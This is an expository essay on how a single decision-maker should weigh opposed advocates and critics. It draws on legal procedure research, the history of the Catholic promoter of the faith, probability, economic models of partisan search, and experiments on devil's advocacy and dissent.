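# How one decision-maker should weigh opposed advocates and critics

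## One decision-maker between two opposed sides

A person who has to settle a hard question can ask one group to argue for a proposal and another to argue against it, and then decide. Trials work this way, as do some company planning meetings and some cabinet meetings, and for centuries the Vatican examined candidates for sainthood in much the same way. The person with the final say is the decision-maker (the judge, in trials and in experiments on debate), and the two groups are the advocates and the critics.

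Control over the evidence matters as much as the arguing. In an adversary procedure, opposed partisans gather the evidence and present it to a separate decision-maker, whereas in a neutral inquiry, investigators with no side gather it for the decision-maker. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker drew a similar distinction in 1978. As Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, summarises it, an inquisitorial procedure leaves the evidence with a central decision-maker, while an adversarial one gives the disputing parties substantial control over it.

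Take a small case. The director of a fund must decide whether to pay $2 million for a programme that has run at ten pilot sites. Similar programmes succeed 40% of the time. The advocates want her to pay and the critics want her to refuse. Both teams have seen all ten results, and each team will present three. So she will hear about six sites at most, and the teams choose which six. (Psychologists who study groups often use a different set-up, the hidden profile, in which the best answer appears only when members pool facts that each alone holds. The fund's teams are not in that position, since either of them could tell her everything.)

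### Votes, bargains and single advisers

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) distinguished adjudication, his term for what courts and arbitrators do, by how the people affected take part in the decision. They are guaranteed an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Having an impartial person make the final decision is not enough. A judge at a livestock show does that, but nothing in the job obliges him to hear arguments about the animals.

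Voting, by contrast, guarantees a participant only that she can cast her own vote. A campaigner may argue as well as any lawyer and sway many other votes, but nobody has to listen to her. Fuller remarks that we don't condemn a voter who dozes off in front of the television as we would a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument. The result of a vote also needs no justification beyond the count. If the fund's board voted on the programme, a majority would carry the vote even if its members had no reasons for their choice.

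In a negotiation, the parties settle the terms, and each has to consent. Fuller's example is a farmer with too many potatoes and few onions, who sensibly trades one for the other. The same trade would be foolish for a neighbour with a storehouse full of onions. The farmer wouldn't know how to defend the bargain on general grounds, leaving aside what each party wanted. Yet people ask judges to defend their decisions that way, and a donor could ask the same of the fund's director. If the director's two teams bargained and split the difference at $1 million, both might be content, but nobody would have shown that half a programme was worth buying.

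Fuller had courts in mind, where the parties claim rights and the court holds the hearing partly because it owes them one. The fund's advocates and critics have no such claim. The director listens to them to get the answer right, so she can change the terms of the hearing whenever doing so would inform her better, which a court often can't do.

The closest alternative to hearing two opposed sides is relying on a single adviser, which is what busy people mostly do. Researchers who run debate experiments call this consultancy: one adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. An adviser who keeps quiet about the bad sites runs little risk if the director has no other source. A critic would have both the knowledge and the motive to mention those sites.

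The arrangement also needs a question that one side can support and the other oppose. Fuller describes a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whichever museum got the Renoir might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither side had a definite claim to prove. He called such problems polycentric, meaning many-centred, and conceded that nearly every dispute is a little polycentric. The arrangement suits a decision on whether to fund one programme, which is close to a yes-or-no question, much better than a decision on how to divide the same $2 million among a dozen programmes.

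### The promoter of the faith

The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith, nicknamed the devil's advocate, argued against making a candidate a saint. *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) gives the usual account of the office's origin, which links it to the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that Pope Sixtus V founded in 1587 to handle such cases.

Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a thesis in canon law, finds that the office developed more slowly. By the 13th century the Church examined candidates through the *contradictorium*, in which two opposing parties argue before an impartial judge. A postulator argued for the candidate, but no single official had the task of arguing against. In 1436 a bishop wanted the Council of Basel to hear from a "procurator of the faith" before it finished with one candidate. Leo X used the title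 "promoter of the faith" in a letter of 1519. The familiar date for the office is the date Sixtus founded the department. His founding document, which Gray dates to January 1588, does not mention the post, and the first permanent holder, Antonio Cerri, took it up only in 1631.

The promoter's role developed from that of a church prosecutor, the *promotor fiscalis*. According to Gray, bishops first appointed such prosecutors so that a judge would not also have to act as accuser. This is a good reason to have critics, because a director who has to think up every objection herself will seem to the advocates, perhaps correctly, to have taken a side.

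Accounts differ slightly on how hard the promoter had to argue against a candidate. Burtsell says he had to write out every possible argument, even slight ones. Gray, in a history of the earlier prosecutors, writes that they did not have to invent objections, and that in 1610 the one who examined Charles Borromeo declared that he had nothing to say against him. Either way, the candidate's side replied to any objections. Molinari, in the encyclopaedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, credits the promoter with stopping several promising cases by raising difficulties nobody could answer, but refers to statistics on this without giving them. The collapse of a case also shows only that the objections influenced the Church's judges, which doesn't prove that the candidate was unworthy.

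In 1983 John Paul II, in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, rebuilt the procedure. An official called a relator now studies each case with outside collaborators and prepares the written position on the candidate's virtues or martyrdom. The promoter chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report. His listed duties do not include opposing anyone. Gray concludes that the formal exchange of written objections and replies in Rome has ended, and cites commentators who say the job of raising objections passed largely to the relator, who also directs the preparation of the case. The Vatican stage thus moved from an adversary procedure towards a neutral inquiry.

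Monsignor Alberto Royo Mejía, who held the office in 2024, sees more continuity. "The idea is the same", he says in Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024). But he also says the relators spot the difficulties first, so a case reaches him "very refined". The purpose may well have survived, but the law no longer provides for an opposed party. Royo also gives a practical reason for the change, unrelated to truth: cases piled up when one promoter had to study them all.

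### Other forms

In a trial, each side's lawyers bring evidence and question the other side's witnesses, and a judge or jury decides. Sevier opens with a road accident case that reached Michigan's Supreme Court in 1959. The injured driver's lawyer asked her how difficult it generally was to cross the junction on a misty night. The defence asked how fast she was driving, whether she had drunk alcohol at a party and how long she had slept. Neither line of questioning was dishonest, but each alone would have given a listener a different picture of the accident.

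Firms use two procedures that are easy to confuse. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to attack a proposal without offering a rival one, just as the old promoter of the faith attacked a candidate and never nominated another. In dialectical inquiry, a team sets the proposal against a counter-proposal built on opposite assumptions. At the fund, a devil's advocate might argue that the pilot sites had unusually keen staff and that ordinary sites won't match them. A dialectical team might assume that families need money more than services and propose giving them the $2 million directly.

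The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy for government, a system in which an executive hears a managed, balanced debate among advisers. The newest form is AI debate, in which two models argue for opposed answers before a judge who may have less knowledge than the models.

### How an argument moves the person who hears it

Suppose an advocate tells the director that one of the pilot sites met its target. If the director checks the site's records and sees that it did, it no longer matters who made the claim.

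Often the director can't check a claim herself. A critic with twenty years of evaluation work says that the site's comparison group was badly chosen, and the director, who has never chosen one, takes his word for it. This is deference, which means believing or doing what someone says because they say it, without checking their reasons. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or bridges rests on deference, and it works well as long as the source is reliable on the subject.

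The presentation may instead be what changes the director's mind. The advocate tells one family's story well and without hesitation, and the director finds that she now favours the programme. Persuasiveness is the power of a presentation to change the decision-maker's mind, whether or not its conclusion is true. Feeling convinced is therefore poor evidence of what convinced her, and the director may sincerely think that she weighed the reasons when she mostly liked the speaker.

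One way to test whether a director is judging the case or the team is a side swap, in which the same teams argue the same question again with their sides exchanged. If she backs the same team both times, she is following the team rather than the case. Giving the same answer both times is more reassuring, though she may have decided before hearing the arguments.

In discussions of deference, "authority" has two meanings. The director has the authority to decide whether to release the money. The evaluator is an authority on comparison groups, so his opinion is a reason to believe what he says about them. Having one kind of authority doesn't give a person the other. The rules for making saints separate the two. Under John Paul II's constitution, the relators attend the theologians' meeting as experts without a vote, and a board of medical experts examines alleged healings. The Pope alone declares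 the result, but his power to do so adds nothing to the medical evidence about a healing.

People confuse the authority to decide with expertise. Staff treat the director's early hunch as information about the programme. A director may also let the evaluator's standing settle whether to spend the money, even though the evaluator is an expert only on whether the programme works, not on what else $2 million could buy.

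### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Working out how far an argument should move someone requires a little probability. A buyer is considering a used van, and 20% of vans of that model have a failing gearbox. That 20% is her prior, the probability she gives to a claim before hearing the evidence. A mechanic drives the van and reports a whine. Failing gearboxes whine 90% of the time and healthy ones 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 90/30 = 3.

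Picture a hundred such vans. Twenty have failing gearboxes, and 18 of those whine. Eighty have sound ones, and 24 of those whine. Of the 42 vans that whine, 18 are failing, so the probability after the evidence, the posterior, is 18/42, or about 43%. The shortcut uses odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is the same 43%. If the mechanic had listened and heard no whine, that would also have been evidence, and the probability would have dropped to 2 in 58, or about 3%.

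If there is a 43% chance that the gearbox is failing, it is probably sound, but the buyer may reasonably walk away because a failed gearbox would cost her more than a missed bargain. The burden of proof is the probability a claim must reach before the decision-maker acts on it. If the buyer's burden of proof for "this gearbox is failing" is 30%, the whine is enough evidence for her to walk away, since 43% exceeds that threshold.

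The likelihood ratio also puts checking, deference and persuasion on one scale. A record that the director has checked can have a very high ratio. A reliable expert's word has a ratio that depends on how often he would say the same thing if it were false. A moving speech that the team could have delivered just as well for a bad programme has a ratio of 1, so it should leave the director's estimate unchanged at 40%.

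## Whether to use opposed sides at all

The fund's director doesn't have to hear two teams. She could order a neutral inquiry, sending an investigator with no stake in the programme to all ten pilot sites. She could ask one experienced evaluator for advice and follow it. Or she could have her staff discuss the programme until they agree. Each of these is less trouble than arranging a debate between two teams, and the investigator would bring back ten results, while the teams would present six at most.

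People who prefer opposed sides usually argue that hearing both cases keeps a decision-maker from settling on her first guess, and that partisans find evidence neutral people would miss. In the early 1970s, Thibaut and Walker, with E. Allan Lind, tested both ideas in the laboratory.

### Offsetting a first guess

To test for bias, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) invented a case in which a man was assaulted in a tavern brawl, responded with force and stood trial for it. They wrote 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had lawfully defended himself and half that he had gone too far. College students acted as judges. The researchers led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty and gave the others no such expectation.

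Some of the judges then heard an adversary version of the trial. Two students sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 facts that helped their side. The remaining judges heard a single person read all 50 facts, sorted into the same two groups.

Damaška (1975) summarises the study's results in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Among judges with no prior expectation, having two people read the facts instead of one made no significant difference. Among judges who expected guilt, significantly more found the man guilty after hearing one reader than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when those judges had heard only the facts that pointed to guilt. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, cites the study as evidence that adversary procedure reduces bias.

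Damaška, a law professor who compared American courts with those of continental Europe, accepted the findings but thought they had little to do with discovering the truth. The student judges received statements that they were apparently meant to take as true and had only to decide whether the force was lawful, so they never weighed evidence. He thought this was closer to listening to closing arguments than to hearing witnesses.

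The researchers also had no independent way to know whether the man had acted lawfully, so the judges who resisted their own expectation may have been the ones who reached the wrong verdict. A procedure can reduce false convictions and still produce more mistakes overall if it lets enough guilty people go.

Damaška also denied that the single reader represented a neutral inquiry. In a continental court the judge questions the witnesses herself, usually after studying a file on the case. In the experiment every judge only listened, and even the single reader had sorted the facts into those for and against. Damaška added that an exact split of 25 facts against 25 is an odd case for studying bias. He compared it to the position of a donkey between two equal haystacks, which will move at the slightest push.

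He reads the result more narrowly, as showing that in a close case two people summing up established facts will counteract an expectation of guilt better than one will. That is still useful to the director, who will often hear people sum up facts that somebody else has established.

But the experiment had no right answer, so it can't show whether the procedure weakens only baseless hunches or every expectation, including the good ones. That difference matters a great deal for her. Her prior of 40% is also an expectation, and a sound one, since it rests on the record of similar programmes. If two energetic teams made her abandon it, she would look less biased but make a worse decision.

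Damaška proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged killing by a drunken driver and list everything a viewer could observe in it. Other people would watch the film and then serve as witnesses. Some judges would question these witnesses themselves, while others would listen to opposed lawyers question them. Each judge would write down what had happened, and the researchers would compare the answers with the film.

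He expected each method to have drawbacks. A judge who reads the file before questioning anyone forms an early theory, asks questions that suit it and listens more readily to answers that fit. Leaving the questioning to lawyers lets a judge keep an open mind for longer, but lawyers omit whatever doesn't help them. A witness may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer preparing him seems to want, and later sincerely remember it that way. Cross-examination can make a reliable witness look shaky. A passive judge also can't ask the question that is bothering her when the answer would help. The fund's director, unlike a juror, can at least interrupt to ask.

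### What partisans look for and what they pass on

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested the claim about finding evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a similar case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. They met at a tavern, where Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had used more force than he needed.

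The students had to buy their facts with points they had been told to save. They had five chances to buy as many as they liked, and each new fact cost more than the one before, to represent the growing effort of a real investigation. Each student then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students were partisans. The researchers told them to advance one party's interests and made their pay depend partly on winning. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict made no difference to their pay. Each student also learned whether the attorney on the other side was a partisan or a neutral. Finally, the researchers controlled the luck of the draw, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. (A neutral student had no side, so the researchers picked a party to count from.)

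Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts ran against them, buying 26 facts to the neutral students' 20. When half the facts favoured them, they bought about 21 on average, against about 23 for the neutral students. When three quarters favoured them, they bought about 18, again against 23. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral student could stop on feeling sure what had happened, and a partisan who was ahead could also stop, but a partisan who was behind had to keep buying to find enough helpful facts.

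The two groups differed far more in what they told the judge. Lind and colleagues scored each student's selection from 0 (passing on the same mixture of facts that the student had found) to 1 (slanting it as far as possible). Across the conditions, neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15 and partisans between 0.81 and 0.97, so partisans passed on almost nothing unfavourable. They let through slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students were so keen to win that they misread some damaging facts as helpful.

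Because the judge hears from both attorneys, the researchers paired the students and calculated what share of the facts reaching the judge favoured each side.

| Facts the pair found | Two neutrals passed on | Two partisans passed on | One partisan and one neutral passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 for the partisan |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | about 36–64 | about 33–67, with the partisan on the weaker side |
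| 75–25 | – | – | 88–12, with the partisan on the stronger side |

Two partisans each hid nearly all the evidence that hurt their own side. When the evidence was evenly split, their omissions cancelled out and the judge still saw a balanced selection. When one side had stronger evidence, the omissions made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

A rough calculation shows that this movement came from the weaker side's extra work. Partisans on the weaker side, facing another partisan, bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter, about 7, helped them. Partisans on the stronger side bought only 17, but three quarters, about 13, helped them. If each side passed on only its helpful facts, the judge would hear 7 against 13, or about 35% to 65%, which is almost exactly what Lind and colleagues report. Had both sides bought the same number of facts, the split would have been 25% to 75%, even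 with each side hiding its unhelpful facts.

The partisans didn't give the judge more facts, either. Pairs of every kind passed on 18 to 20 distinct facts, with no reliable difference between the kinds.

Lind and colleagues saw some benefit in the tilt towards the losing side. The first facts found may be unrepresentative by chance, and neutral investigators will report them without correcting the skew. Partisans on the losing side will look for more facts. The researchers conceded that when the early facts are representative, the tilt will lead the judge to underrate the stronger case.

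The experiment supports the underdog's extra search less than that suggests. The researchers fixed the mixture of facts in advance, so a student who started with 25% favourable facts kept finding 25% however long the search lasted. More searching could not reveal that the early facts were misleading. The tilt also appears when there is nothing to correct. If the early facts look balanced but the full record is lopsided, neither partisan has a special reason to keep searching, so nobody corrects the false impression.

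The most worrying result for the fund's director is the one about pairing a partisan with a neutral, because offices easily end up with this arrangement. The programme's manager passes on only good news, while a finance officer, asked for a balanced view, passes on both good and bad, so the director hears an even record as 60–40 in favour. She would do better with two neutrals or two opposed partisans.

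The students were beginners playing for points, and the neutral pairs were still two people handing facts to a listener. Damaška's complaint that a neutral inquiry needs an active judge therefore applies here too. But the experiment measured what people looked for separately from what they passed on, and a director who only watched two teams perform would see only what they passed on.

### Paying for the search

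The students who were ahead stopped early because more digging wasn't worth it to them. Economists have asked how to pay people so that they keep looking. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two partisans can be cheaper than one neutral investigator when pay can depend only on the final decision. Here is a simplified version of their argument, with invented figures for the fund.

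Suppose the director can fund the full programme, close it, or let the pilot run for another year. She will let the pilot run unless new evidence favours one of the other two options. One search may find solid evidence for funding, and another may find solid evidence for closing. Each search costs $10,000 in effort and has a 30% chance of success. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the pilot continues.

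The director can't see whether anyone has searched. An investigator who reports nothing may have searched hard or not at all. So the director can't pay for effort, and in this version she can't pay for findings either. She can only offer a bonus that depends on her final decision.

Take the neutral investigator first. If the director pays her when the pilot continues, she can collect by doing nothing. So the bonus has to come when the director changes course, in either direction. With one search, that happens 30% of the time. With two searches, it happens when exactly one of them succeeds:

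$$(0.3 \times 0.7) + (0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.42$$

The second search costs the investigator another $10,000 and raises her chance of a bonus by only 12 percentage points. She will do it only if the bonus is at least $10,000/0.12, or about $83,300. She will earn the bonus 42% of the time, so the director pays $35,000 on average for work that costs her $20,000.

The director could instead give the two searches to partisans. The advocate gets a bonus only if she funds the programme, and the critic gets one only if she closes it. An advocate who doesn't search can't get the bonus, while one who does gets it when he finds something and the critic doesn't, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A bonus of $10,000/0.21, about $47,600, is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile. Each partisan earns $10,000 on average, so the director gets both searches for an average of $20,000.

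If $K$ is the cost of a search and $x$ its chance of success, the smallest bonuses that work are

$$w_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{K}{x(1-2x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{partisan}} = \frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

A neutral investigator's second finding can cancel the value of her first. As $x$, the chance that a search succeeds, approaches one half, the bonus needed to make her do both searches grows without limit, and above one half no bonus works. If each search had a 60% chance of success, one search would change the director's mind 60% of the time and two searches only 48%, so she would deliberately skip the second. An advocate never faces that choice, because the critic is responsible for finding the evidence that could cancel hers.

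The saving comes from setting the two investigators' bonuses against each other. Hiring a second neutral person doesn't help by itself. If both investigators earn a bonus whenever the director changes course, searching still raises each one's chance of earning it by only 12 percentage points, so each needs a bonus of $83,300, and together they cost $70,000 on average.

Opposed bonuses also make it harder to hide evidence. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides gets nothing if she reports it all, so she has a reason to hide the evidence for one side. When an advocate and a critic are rewarded for opposite cases, the advocate can't hide what the critic has found.

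The argument depends on several conditions that often fail. One is that both sides search. If the fund's critics are too busy to search, the advocates will still find something 30% of the time, and the director will fund the programme every time they do. In nine cases out of a hundred, the critics would have found something just as solid, and she would have let the pilot run. She can protect herself only if she knows that the critics didn't search. When one side has less money, skill or access to the records, she can learn little from its silence.

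The evidence also has to be solid enough for the director to tell a real finding from a confident story. If she can't, both sides will put their effort into the story. A search also sometimes turns up facts that hurt the searcher's own case. An advocate will keep those to herself, as the law students did, so they will reach the director only if the critic can find them independently.

The argument also assumes that the director can pay only by outcome. If she can recognise good evidence, she could instead pay $33,300 for each solid finding, whichever side it supports, and one neutral investigator would do both searches for $20,000 on average, the same as two partisans. In this simple version, the case for partisans therefore depends on her being unable to reward findings. In *Partisan Advocates*, a later economic model that allows payment for the information provided, partisans are still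 cheaper to hire than impartial agents. So the advantage can survive in other settings, but a director shouldn't assume that it will.

Both teams at the fund have already seen the ten site results, so nobody needs a bonus to find them. The model applies to work nobody has done yet, such as visiting the failed sites to learn why they failed. Few charities will offer a $47,600 bonus for that, but people also work hard to avoid losing an argument. Simply being assigned a side may provide some of the motivation. Engel describes an experiment in which participants randomly assigned to represent a plaintiff or a defendant became partisan while still believing they were impartial.

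### Experiments on planning meetings

Firms seldom assign staff to argue against one another. They usually rely on an expert's report or hold a meeting where people talk until they agree. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* defines the expert approach as basing a firm's strategy on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Participants in that experiment read about a company and then received an expert's report, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical treatment, in writing or on videotape. They then proposed their own strategies, as did people in a control group.

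Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus discussion. Groups that used either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups reported being happier, more accepting of the decision and keener to work together again.

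Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups with their own members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than the average of their members, but consensus groups did not. Engel's survey has a similar finding about judges. In an experiment by Van Dijk, Sonnemans and colleagues (2014), panels made fewer errors than single judges, but counting the members' votes was enough to get the benefit.

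Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). They also warn that disagreement quickly stops helping as conflict grows more intense. *Uncovering hidden profiles* gives an example of the risk. Teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams in free discussion but also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

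The experiments disagree on which form of structured conflict is better. Contrary to the 1986 result, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, although the groups using it took longer to produce a plan. They reported this result from 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Valacich and Schwenk also favoured devil's advocacy in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, where its users considered more alternatives and made better choices.

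Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. The settings could explain this difference, since the experiments mostly used students and the case studies involved practising managers with a leader in charge. A success story from one company also doesn't show how the same managers would have done with a different method.

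Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the methods. Many used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of presentation affected results on such tasks, and questioned whether earlier experimenters had tested either method fairly.

A director needn't worry much about which of the two to pick. The finding that either one beats a meeting that seeks agreement is more consistent, but it too has limits. The planning experiments generally measure the quality of a written plan, not whether the company later prospers. In the group experiments, the people who argue also decide, while the fund's director listens and decides alone. Bad feeling might matter less in her case because the teams don't have to agree, or more if the losing team then has to run the programme.

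### Matching the procedure to the decision

A careful, neutral analyst should collect the ten site results, because they already exist, anyone can check them, and collecting them takes no special motivation. With a table of all ten, the director no longer depends on which six the teams choose to show her. Neutral inquiry works well whenever the facts are in known places and the director can see whether someone has looked there. It is also the better choice when a question has many possible answers and two teams would cover only two of them.

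The weakness of relying on one neutral analyst is that he may stop too soon. Lind and colleagues expected neutral attorneys to stop searching once they felt confident, and Damaška worried that a judge's early theory would shape her questions. So the director should be suspicious if the analyst's conclusion matches his first guess, if he can't name the strongest fact against it, or if his investigation never reached the awkward sites. Any of these is a reason to send someone else to try to prove him wrong.

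A single expert is enough when the question falls within his field, he has a good record on similar questions, and he gains nothing from either answer. One expert is also enough when the stakes are small, as in the choice of a $500 printer. The director should worry if the expert can't say what would have changed his mind, or if his recommendation would create work for him. She may not be able to judge the quality of the advice herself. Engel reports an experiment in which judges failed to respond to differences in the validity and reliability of expert testimony. The AI experiments that compare consultancy with debate are also relevant to this weakness.

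Consensus discussion is useful when the people in the room must carry out the decision, and when a decent plan they all support would work better than a superior one that half of them resent. Fast agreement is a warning that the discussion may be adding little. The director can test for this by asking everyone to write down a preference before the meeting. If the group then chooses the option that most people wrote down, the discussion may have won her some goodwill but has probably added little judgement. If the written preferences differ, she already has real critics. In a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real differences of opinion protected groups against one-sided searching for information better than an assigned devil's advocate did.

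Opposed sides are most useful when the director already has a favourite, when she has no good way to watch people search for evidence, and when both teams have enough time and access to do the work. She should also be able to check the evidence, and the question should be close to yes or no. The fund's argument over what the ten results mean fits these conditions, since it is about whether the staff at the pilot sites were unusually keen and whether ordinary sites would do as well. A critic has much more reason to attack a view on those questions than the analyst who formed it.

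So the director can divide the work, with a neutral analyst collecting the results and two teams arguing about them. Damaška describes a similar division in continental courts, where the judge does most of the questioning and the two sides then give one-sided assessments of the same evidence. If the director has only one proposal and little time, a devil's advocate is enough. A counter-proposal takes more work, but is worthwhile when she suspects the proposal addresses the wrong problem, as it would if families needed money more than services.

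She can also use the analyst's table to check whether the argument is helping. If seven or eight of the ten sites missed their targets and the hearing still felt evenly balanced, the side with the weaker case has probably worked harder, and she should go back to the table before deciding. She should also look for facts in the table that neither team mentioned, because, as Damaška points out, the two parties sometimes share an interest in keeping a fact from the judge. At the fund, both teams might prefer not to discuss the sites that nobody visited. If one team keeps saying that it couldn't get the records, she isn't yet hearing two sides, and should either get it the records or hand the question back to the analyst.

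## Choosing and instructing the advocates and the critics

After the analyst has put the ten site results in a table, the fund's director still needs people to argue about what they mean. The programme's manager will volunteer as an advocate, but critics are harder to find. Perhaps nobody on the staff doubts the programme, or the only doubter is a junior analyst who would rather not say so in front of the manager.

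### Sincere critics and assigned ones

The director can appoint a critic or look for someone who already disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks the difference matters a great deal, and describes two experiments on it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people would start low, and every participant did, choosing less than $150,000 on a scale that ran past $525,000. All the messages they then read were scripted. Some participants met no disagreement. Others read a case for high compensation from a group member who seemed to believe it. The rest read the same case from a member who argued it because the experimenter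 had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own and gave both sides a fair amount of attention. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly defended their initial figure. The assigned critic seems to have helped them convince themselves they had been right.

One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted objections every time. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with her objections, or knew she agreed with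 them. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions and scored higher on a measure that combined quantity and quality. It made no difference which of the three devil's advocates a group had faced. So a dissenter lost her effect once the experimenter had asked her to make her objections, even when everyone knew she believed them. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change her mind.

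Because the script never varied, these results isolate how listeners react to the label. They don't measure the critic's effort, which probably puts assigned critics at a further disadvantage. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument and often lets the majority win. Officials can also get used to a house critic. The political scientist Alexander George cites an account of how American policymakers "domesticated" their devil's advocates on Vietnam, whose objections changed very little because everyone expected them.

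Still, neither experiment used a problem with a right answer, and a longer list of solutions matters more to people designing a programme than to a director deciding whether to pay for one. In Schwenk's pooled experiments, assigned critics improved judgement compared with having no critic. An assigned critic can give the director a fact she lacked, even if she discounts the critic.

Real dissenters and an appointed devil's advocate may also work well together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the habit of putting more money into a failing course of action in three-person groups. Members either preferred the same option or disagreed, and some groups were asked to appoint a devil's advocate. The habit was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. In the earlier study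 of employees and managers, where real disagreement did more than the assigned role, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues traced part of the benefit to confidence, which suggests that critics are useful partly because people who feel less certain look at more evidence.

If the junior analyst doubts the programme, the director should ask her to argue what she already thinks, without announcing her as the devil's advocate. If nobody in the organisation has doubts, the director can look for a critic outside it. The Catholic Church did this after its 1983 reform, when it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the scrutiny anyway, but she offers no evidence.

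The director can also ask the people who favor a decision to argue against it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She compares the effect to a clone of authentic dissent. That is in tension with her own finding that role-play can't reproduce authentic dissent, but a person who has to attack her own decision for several days may well take the attack more seriously than one who listens to a colleague do it for ten minutes. Nobody knows how much the exercise helps, because there is no otherwise identical firm that skips it.

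In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, the philosopher Agnes Callard defends devil's advocates on different grounds. She argues that when a group has to punish or venerate someone, it needs a judgement that it has reasoned its way to and can call its own. Methods that avoid bias by avoiding discussion can't produce such a judgement, whereas a devil's advocate protects the discussion from bias by taking part in it. A $2 million grant is a less solemn matter, but the director will have to explain any refusal to people who worked on the pilot, and that will be easier if someone has already argued the point with them.

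### Giving both sides similar strength

A sincere critic with no standing will lose to a manager who has built up standing over twenty years. George addressed this problem in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), which proposed that presidents manage disagreement among their advisers and stop trying to suppress it.

He set three conditions. The advisers need roughly similar resources, which include competence, information, analytical help, standing with the president and skill in persuasion. Someone at the president's level has to supervise the debate, and there has to be enough time for it. His notes add less obvious resources, such as powerful friends outside the government and responsibility for carrying out the policy, which makes other people listen. The fund's programme manager has both, since she knows the donors and will run the programme.

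George assigned supervision of the debate to an official he called the custodian, who doesn't take part in it. The custodian strengthens whichever side is weaker, brings in people to argue for options that nobody is defending, and arranges independent checks on what everyone assumes. At the fund, an assistant could fill this role by getting the critics the same records as the advocates, lending them a statistician, and postponing the hearing if they have had only two days to prepare.

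The most useful of these tasks may be finding someone to defend an option that everybody has a reason to avoid. George takes an example from I. M. Destler, another political scientist, who studied how Richard Nixon came to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, and mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change, so the question reached Nixon only after the White House had ordered a formal study.

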